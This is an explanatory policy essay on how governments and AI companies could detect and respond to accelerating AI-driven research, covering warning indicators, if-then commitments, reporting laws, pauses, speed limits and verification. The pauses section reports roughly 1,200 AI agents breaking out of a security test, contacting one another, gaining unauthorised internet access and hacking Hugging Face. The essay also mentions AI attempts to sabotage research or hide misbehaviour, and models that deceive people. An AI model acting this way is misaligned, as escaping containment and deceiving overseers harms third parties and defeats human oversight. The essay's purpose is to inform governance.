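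## Noticing the acceleration and agreeing responses in advance

If a government waits to see whether research is speeding up before it builds a vaccine factory, it has to find out in time. It then has to decide what to do while AI systems keep improving.

Suppose that a measure of AI capability, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles every *T* months, and that a rule takes *L* months from the first warning until it comes into force. By then the best systems are

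2^(*L*/*T*)

times past the warning level. With a doubling time of four months, which is close to several recent estimates, a rule that takes twelve months applies to systems eight times past that level. A response that takes three months applies to systems 1.7 times past it. An eightfold increase in task length doesn't mean eight times the danger, but the rule may no longer fit the systems it covers.

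Agreeing in advance removes part of this delay. Suppose that, of the twelve months, governments spend two confirming the warning, seven agreeing what to do and three doing it. If they settle the response beforehand, the delay falls to five months, and the systems reach 2.4 times the warning level instead of eight times. Confirming the warning and carrying out the response would still take as long, so anything that needs years of construction would still come too late.

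By the same calculation, if a system becomes dangerous once it can complete 80-hour tasks, a twelve-month response has to start when systems reach 10 hours, while a three-month response can wait until about 48 hours. At 10 hours, many people will doubt that a response is needed. The warning has to come even earlier if progress accelerates. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the earlier worked example, systems reach about 25 times the warning level after twelve months.

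### What could give warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The table describes six of them. The last column gives the paper's rating of how sensitive the information is, which affects whether a company would share it.

| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Main weakness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
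| Scores on AI research tasks | AI does well without human help | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects | Low |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report saving more time | People misjudge their own productivity | Low |
| AI's part in major decisions | Managers adopt AI proposals almost unchanged | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
| Use of computing power | More of it runs AI researchers inside the company | Companies may sort their uses differently | High |
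| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs grow faster than wages | Larger training runs have the same effect | Moderate |
| Permission lists | AI may start training runs without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules | Moderate to high |

Test scores can give the earliest warning, because a developer can test a system before giving it any work. They are also the easiest data for outsiders to collect. But a high score does not show how much of a company's research is done by AI. The indicators that measure this mostly record automation that has already happened, and companies hold nearly all of the data for them. Outsiders can estimate some of it, for example by working out computing use from a company's spending or counting its researchers on LinkedIn.

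In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new AI systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before anyone outside noticed. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose which ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps only of totals for the whole industry. The best measures to report include computing use, capital share, AI's part in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour.

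A single indicator can easily mislead. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, mainly salaries, so its capital share is 75%. If computing costs triple and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. AI systems doing research might account for the increase, but so might one enormous training run or a shortage of chips. Figures on how the company uses its computing power would help identify the cause. Staff numbers are ambiguous too. They should fall once AI can do the whole job, but they might rise before then, because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some tasks.

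Small changes in an indicator can also hide large changes in speed. If AI's share of the work rose from 90% to 99%, research could become ten times faster, but an official watching that share might think little had changed.

Companies might understate automation if they expected the government to step in. Independent organisations could check some of the figures, as they already do with test scores, or collect the data themselves by surveying a company's researchers.

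### How soon an observer could be sure

Even with perfect data, it takes time to tell an acceleration from a run of luck. In the October preprint *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how long this takes under simplified conditions. They start from the feedback equation Chan and colleagues use, but replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random moments.

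An observer has to choose between two explanations. Under steady progress, the average wait between improvements never changes. Under accelerating progress, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next one by the same percentage. The observer knows the normal waiting time and that percentage, sees every improvement as it happens, and decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Let ℓ (the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the rate of progress) measure the acceleration. Li and colleagues prove that when ℓ is small, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

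*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3),

where *z* depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, *z* is 1.645 and the formula becomes *n* = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3).

The exponent comes from the way evidence builds up. After *k* improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by *k*ℓ, so later waiting times differ more from the normal ones and provide more evidence. The total evidence grows roughly in proportion to ℓ²*n*³, and the observer needs a fixed amount to recognise the acceleration. If each improvement adds an eighth as much acceleration, the observer has to see four times as many improvements, but the total acceleration by then, *n*ℓ, is only half as large. Progress in many small steps is therefore easier to recognise early than progress in a few big jumps.

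The table gives their exact results for the earlier worked example, where *r* is 1.39 and software quality initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement raises software quality by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

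The last column counts the months until software quality in the model becomes infinite. That would not happen in reality, so the column is more useful for comparing the rows than for predicting dates. If improvements come as doublings, the observer becomes sure only when research is already more than ten times faster than at the start.

Li and colleagues also calculate when a response has to begin if the observer already knows that progress is accelerating. With improvements that double software quality, a twelve-month response has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The worked example starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late by this standard, as there is a 14% chance that the explosion comes within the twelve months. A plan tied to the current doubling time would be safer than one tied to a date, because the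 time left depends on the doubling time.

These results come from a model, and Li and colleagues state that their figures are not forecasts. Real observers would have a harder task because they would not know the exact normal waiting time, the size of each step or when the acceleration began. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably. But real observers might also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as the surveys and spending figures above.

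Simply counting improvements does not work either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The total depends on whether an observer counts manuscripts or families, and neither number measures how much the results will help anyone build better AI.

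### What the law makes companies report

Three sets of rules already require some reporting from the leading companies. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. Chan and colleagues find that such rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

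*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the relevant laws in detail as they stood in January. The two American laws mention internal use and apply to systems that a company uses "extensively", but neither defines the word. Companies must send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test results behind them, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check. The laws also don't define which changes to a system would require an update between summaries. If capability doubles every four months, systems can become 1.7 times as capable from one summary to the next.

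Deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. At the same rate, capability grows by about 9% in 15 days. But developers report an incident only after something has gone wrong, and research could speed up a great deal without any incident. California protects certain employees who report problems, which New York's law did not do when Kwon and Casper wrote. New York, unlike California, requires developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask about. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York has since finalised its law, which takes effect in January 2027, so some details may have changed.

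The European rules can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempt only systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. But developers have to give the authorities a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For internal systems, officials mostly have to rely on a general document about how the company manages risk. Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide for themselves which changes are material.

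Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to rules designed for products that leave development and go on sale on a particular day. A system that a company uses for research may have no such day, because staff can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with immediate access to monitoring data.

To fill the gaps, Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on metrics such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They also raise the possibility of placing independent auditors inside some companies, or having outsiders test AI systems before companies use them internally. These steps could shorten the time it takes to confirm a warning, but people would still have to decide how to respond.

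### How an if-then commitment works

A trigger is an observable condition that sets off a response, and an *if-then commitment* is an advance agreement on both. To be usable, the commitment has to specify the condition, a test for whether it holds, the response, and who decides. Without a test, people will argue about whether the condition has been met when they most need to act, and if nobody has the job of deciding, everyone can wait for somebody else.

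Holden Karnofsky argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. In one of his examples, if an AI model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users cannot easily get it to do so. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that point can still agree on what should happen if it does. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away should expect the commitment to impose little burden for decades. The commitment also gives a company a reason to develop safeguards early, so that it doesn't have to hold back a finished product while working on them.

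In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for responding to the acceleration itself, set at the point when AI has automated 50% of machine-learning research labour. This has the advantage of coming fairly early. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would go only twice as fast, so there might still be time to respond before a tenfold speed-up.

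The 50% is hard to measure. At Anthropic, a trigger based on AI's share of approved code (over 80%) would already have gone off, but one based on the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision (26% in August) would not. The second figure was 1% in March, so if it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 50% around January 2027. That is a crude projection from a company's ratings of its own work, but it suggests there is little time to agree on definitions.

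As an invented example, a complete agreement might depend on the share of a company's research tasks that AI completes, weighted by the time a person would need for them. An outside auditor measures this share every month on a random sample of tasks. If it passes 50%, the company sends the government its full data on computing use within a week and gives AI systems no new permissions until the auditor has reviewed the company's oversight. A named regulator has ten days to decide whether the share has passed 50%.

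### What companies did with their own triggers

The main AI companies have had commitments of this kind for several years, including some about automated research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Anthropic's policy bases its threshold on fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

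Both conditions are hard to test. Observing two years of progress in one calendar year would take up to a year, and capability could rise eightfold in that time. OpenAI's condition allows an earlier judgement, but people could reasonably disagree about how much a good assistant helps.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. It dropped that promise in version 3, from February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

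A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the most advanced AI may soon belong to someone less careful, and the danger arrives almost as early as before. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip safety work. The episode is also evidence about voluntary commitments in general. Anthropic could rewrite the promise whenever it chose, and the drawbacks of keeping it had become clearer as the capabilities it was meant to address came nearer.

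OpenAI has acted on one of the triggers it published in advance. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. After OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). However, OpenAI itself wrote the condition, tested the model, chose the response and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

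### Late warnings, false alarms and moved thresholds

People may confirm that a condition has been met only when it is too late to respond. One remedy is to set the warning level far enough below the dangerous level to leave time for a response. Another is to act when nobody can rule the condition out, without waiting for proof, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The drawback is that some responses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

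Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An official who tests for acceleration once a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years if the tests are independent. Li and colleagues warn that their error rates apply to a single decision, not to repeated tests. After a few false alarms, companies will resent the interruptions, and ministers may ignore the next warning even if it is real.

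Requiring two different indicators to agree would reduce false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month and their errors are independent, the chance that both go off together at least once in two years is about 6%. But their errors would often be connected, since a company that has just bought many more chips might set off several indicators at once. Waiting for agreement could also delay a correct warning. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for responses that would do more harm if the alarm were false. One indicator might be enough to send in an auditor, which would do little harm, while a limit on training might require two.

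Companies and governments will also argue about whether a system has crossed a threshold, especially if a lot of money depends on the answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult even to define precisely when an intelligence explosion starts. An outside body can apply a test that everyone accepted beforehand, but a developer may still train its systems to score just below the limit, or ask for a higher limit as it approaches. Some requests to move a threshold are reasonable, because a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A rule that any change must be public and take effect only after six months would allow corrections and make it harder to escape a response that is already due, but it would also keep a bad test in use for those six months.

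A trigger can also be abused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed mechanism that lets a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A published condition that applies to all companies reduces that risk. So does a right to appeal to a court, provided the response stays in force while the court decides.

### Laws that expire and powers to adjust

A response written years ahead may not suit the situation that eventually triggers it. For example, a rule that limits the size of training runs would not cover a company that kept improving one model after its main training. Legislators have two common ways to keep such a rule from doing lasting damage.

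A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Several sections of the US Patriot Act had one, including the section used to justify the mass collection of telephone records. That section was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to vote, and Congress replaced the programme with a more limited one. But Congress had already extended the section several times, so an expiry date forces a decision without ensuring that it is careful. Fixed dates also work poorly when the speed of research changes. If a law lasts five years and research goes ten times faster throughout, legislators reconsider it after 50 years of progress at today's pace. They could instead make the law expire when a condition is met, such as when the best AI systems become four times as capable as they were when it passed.

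*Delegated powers* let an agency or minister change details of a law without passing a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Such a change could take effect in months, whereas the Act took more than three years. But the Commission first has to notice that the number is out of date, and it can use the power only within limits that legislators set years earlier.

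Expiry removes a rule that nobody wants any more but cannot strengthen a weak one. Delegation lets officials strengthen or weaken a rule quickly, but it gives a few of them a great deal of power when AI companies have strong reasons to lobby them. Legislators could combine the two by giving a regulator emergency powers that begin only when a trigger is met and end after six months unless the legislature votes to extend them. The regulator could then act within days, and legislators would have six months to debate a response already in force. Legislators could pass these powers now, before anyone knows which company will meet the trigger first.

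## Changing the pace and the order of progress

A regulator with emergency powers would most obviously use them to make AI companies slow down. The time gained would depend on which work stops, when it stops and who carries on. People could also gain time by letting the acceleration start earlier and spread over more years, or by developing protective inventions before dangerous ones.

### What a pause gains

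Suppose research is going ten times faster than today and everyone stops for a year. The pause delays the amount of progress that would take ten years at today's pace, but it gives legislators and factory builders only one more year. The treaty in the first example needed eight years and had three, so the pause would have to last five years, delaying fifty years of progress at today's pace.

If AI makes research ten times faster, a one-year pause to prepare gives up ten years of progress at today's pace, but it delays each later invention, whether a cure or a weapon, by only one year. The ten-year figure matters most when a rival doesn't pause, because the rival gains that much progress during the year, compared with one year's worth if the pause happened today.

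The table uses the earlier example of a weapon that is 40 years away at today's pace but would arrive in 6.7 years if research became ten times faster three years from now.

| Measure | Years until the weapon arrives | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 0 |
| AI development stops for a year before the speed-up | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| All research on the weapon stops for a year during the speed-up | 7.7 | 1.0 |
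| AI training stops for a year during the speed-up, but existing AI keeps working | 6.7 | 0 |
| Research never goes more than five times faster | 10.4 | 3.7 |

Once AI systems can do research in biology, halting the training of better ones doesn't stop that research. It would only prevent a further speed-up, which this simple example leaves out. Against weapons that AI helps to invent, a pause in AI development therefore gains more time before the speed-up than during it. But an early pause also postpones AI's help with protection. In the earlier example, the treaty verification method took 7.2 years if governments waited to work on it until AI could help. Halting research on the weapon for a year would delay the weapon just long enough for the method to be ready. Halting AI development for a year before the speed-up would not be enough, because it would also delay the method, to 8.2 years.

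The case for a late pause is stronger for dangers from AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can learn far more from them. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Bostrom's calculations also favoured a late pause, because he assumed that safety work would go fastest once a dangerous system existed.

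Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He says a pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, not one or two.

The two men disagree about timing largely because they disagree about how long alignment will take. If it takes two more years, those years are best spent working with the most informative systems available. If it takes ten, no company or country is far enough ahead to wait that long alone, so a short pause is most useful for negotiating a longer one.

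### Proposals and pauses in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The next month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

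Also in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a security test that each was supposed to take alone. They contacted one another, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

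Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because of the Hugging Face incident in September and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time at what it called a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

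On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its measures cover how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they improve their models.

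By late November both leading companies had published more specific plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve.

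### Speed limits

The most concrete proposal is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency extend the period. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

Ord's argument about generation time shows why this could work. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the time it takes software quality to double falls from 4.5 months to about two weeks. A 75-day wait would matter little at first, but later it would prevent a rapid series of models from each improving the next. Fewer than five rounds of improvement could then fit into a year, compared with 26 if the wait were 14 days.

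The gain is still modest, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. Lifland's group has estimated the delays, giving medians with wide uncertainty. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continued during those six weeks, and the company can use the results in the postponed run.

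Lifland's group assumed the rule covered every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation almost too short to discuss. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level. Six waits would total 12 weeks, but they would delay reaching that level by the full 12 weeks only if all other progress stopped during each wait.

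A government could instead limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, one of the options Chan and colleagues suggest. With a limit of fourfold a year, the twelve-month rule in the earlier example would apply to systems at four times the warning level instead of eight.

Such a limit needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI proposes combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much better at research.

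Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Experts can't yet reliably judge whether a particular model is safe enough, so he expects disputes over any rule that depends on such judgements. Inspectors could at least count chips. But better software could still make each chip more productive, so governments might have to lower the limit repeatedly.

### Checking that rivals slow down too

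Each company would probably slow down if the others did too, but fears losing its position if it slows alone, a view that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports among AI developers. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains a more radical answer. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival qualified, and a company that believed itself the most careful might never find one that did.

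An agreement is easier to keep if each side can see that the others are keeping it. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei's embedded evaluators would address this by working alongside a company's employees, as some bank supervisors do, so they could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit evaluators. But according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

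The same problem would be much worse between the United States and China. Inspectors would need to know where each country's advanced chips were and be reasonably sure that there were no large secret data centres. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers, run AI researchers or train a new model, and an agreement might restrict only some of those uses. Each government would want proof of all this from the other without revealing its own software or military work.

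Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of checks in *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025), which Chan and colleagues cite. Some rely on security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people such as whistleblowers. Using several methods makes cheating harder, because a country that tampers with its chips must still keep its engineers quiet. Many of the technical methods still need to be built and tested against someone determined to defeat them.

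Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If they visit every three months and a cheating country's research goes ten times faster than today, the country makes the equivalent of two and a half years of today's progress between visits. Continuous monitoring would remove the gaps between visits, but it would require more trust in the equipment.

AI might help countries verify each other's promises. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests using AI inspectors that could examine secret information and report only whether a promise had been kept. Each side would have to trust the inspector, whoever trained it, and the hardware it ran on. People could start building and testing such systems now, while each side has less to hide than it may later.

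Lifland prefers an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which he wrote with Larsen, Dean and colleagues. If China refused to agree, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. This fallback works only while the lead lasts. A country six months ahead can stop for at most six months before a rival at full speed catches up.

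### The case against slowing down

Delaying useful AI also delays its benefits. About 62 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he holds this belief or how he would find out if it were wrong.

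The drawbacks of a slowdown depend on which activities it restricts. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to research that makes AI more capable, so doctors and biologists could use a new model during the wait. A general ban on large training runs would delay medical uses too. Longer delays would postpone most later benefits under any rule.

Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal on competitive grounds, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was also hostile, Romero writes, dismissing Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making. The Chinese criticism has some basis, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. The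 restrictions could lengthen the American lead and leave more room for caution, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less demanding than a limit on research.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies can hold back individual products, as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But delaying a release does little to slow research if staff can still use the model, and one company's decision does not bind the others.

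A government could also misuse the power to stop AI development, for instance to favour one company. American officials already have some of this power. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Amodei would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases, but only through a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable, but prefers them to letting companies judge the dangers of their own work.

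Companies may also find it hard to agree on a method. In October, Altman described three proposals the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between companies, but its proposal doesn't name anyone to verify them or set a penalty for breaking them. Anthropic would rely on law, which takes longer. Amodei says some agreements between companies need government support to be legal, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

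### Starting the acceleration earlier

People could try to start the acceleration sooner and make it less steep, rather than delay it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this as one way to slow the fastest period of change. If researchers make algorithms more efficient now, there will be less room for improvement when AI takes over the research. The software feedback loop would then run out of easy gains, or run short of computing power, before it reached such a high speed. People would also have useful AI advisers for longer before the greatest dangers arrived.

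Suppose software can double in quality ten times, becoming about a thousand times better, before it reaches a ceiling. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about 12 days. If human researchers had already achieved five of those doublings before the loop began, and its first doubling still took 4.5 months, its fifth and last would take about six weeks, making progress at its fastest only about a quarter as fast as in the first case.

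Starting the speed-up earlier also brings the danger closer unless the peak speed-up falls far enough. With a tenfold speed-up that begins in year three, the weapon arrives after 6.7 years, and people have AI's help for 3.7 of them. With a fivefold speed-up that begins in year one, it arrives after 8.8 years, and people have AI's help for 7.8 of them. With an eightfold speed-up that begins in year one, it arrives after 5.9 years. Starting two years early delays the weapon only if the speed-up is less than about 6.8-fold. Nobody can predict the effect of today's research on a future peak with anything like that precision.

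A more basic objection is that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. If AI becomes uncontrollable after the third doubling, a slower seventh doubling won't help. Häggström compared Amodei's plan to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison applies even more to an early start, which is like driving towards the edge sooner in the hope of going more slowly when close to it.

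The argument is also convenient for AI companies, since it supports what they already want to do. Better algorithms might attract more investment and therefore more chips, which would raise the later peak. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks the company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry if it is a leading developer, but admits that being one speeds up the field.

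Much of the chance to start early may already be gone. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times. An early start could still be useful in fields where AI advice would help with preparation and the risks of progress are small, but it is much harder to justify for AI research as a whole.

### Getting protection first

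People who want to speed up progress can choose to speed up protective technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He thought it more realistic to influence the order in which technologies arrive than to prevent a feasible and profitable one forever. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay biological weapons.

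Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), and distinguished several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, as when a developer trains an AI model to refuse requests for virus designs. It can defend people against the harm, as an air filter does. Or it can replace the risky technology, as when a laboratory finds a way to test vaccines without live viruses. An advantage of substitutes is that people may adopt them for convenience, without thinking about catastrophe.

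When progress is accelerating rapidly, getting a protective tool only a few months sooner might mean having it before the danger arrives. Forethought thinks that people could bring some AI applications forward by only weeks or months, because companies already have strong reasons to build them. Applications that promise less profit, or that few people have thought of, might come many months or even years sooner with help.

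Much of this help is ordinary work. Somebody could collect examples of serious errors in past government decisions to train an AI adviser to catch new ones. A good test of AI negotiators would give developers a target, and offering a prize for designing one might produce better tests than a single team would. Other projects need software that connects an existing model to the right tools, or a version that cautious officials are willing to use. Once AI does most of the research, which projects get computing power may matter more than any of these. Forethought recommends that about 30% of people who work on existential risk focus on such applications now, rising to perhaps more than half later.

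One group can often do protective work without anyone else's agreement, but delaying a dangerous invention requires everyone able to make it to hold back. Suppose that ten laboratories could make the invention and each has a 90% chance of obeying a ban. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten obey is only 35%, and a single violation can defeat the ban. Now suppose that ten teams try to build a protective tool, and that one success may be enough. If each team independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

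This advantage disappears if the tool protects people only when nearly everyone uses it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and better AI could make the screening more accurate. But a criminal can take a rejected order to a company that doesn't screen, so governments would have to require screening everywhere. Similarly, a new vaccine can't protect a population until factories have made enough doses.

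Some tools help attackers as much as defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help developers fix them or criminals exploit them. Even a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Giving defenders the system first helps only if they can finish their repairs before others obtain something similar. In biology, a model that predicts how a virus escapes immunity could help someone design a better vaccine, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

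Forethought finds the same problem in tools for cooperation. A system that helps governments reach agreements could also help a small group seize and keep power. Technology that makes promises binding would support treaties, but it would also make threats more believable and could permanently commit people to choices they later regret. Even alignment research has this problem, since a more reliable AI system is also more useful to a company that wants to speed up its research.

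Before funding a tool, a government could therefore ask how much it would help someone trying to cause harm, and whether defenders could use it sooner than attackers. Air filters and outbreak detection systems do well on both counts. They hardly help someone design a virus, and a hospital or city can install them without waiting for its neighbours.
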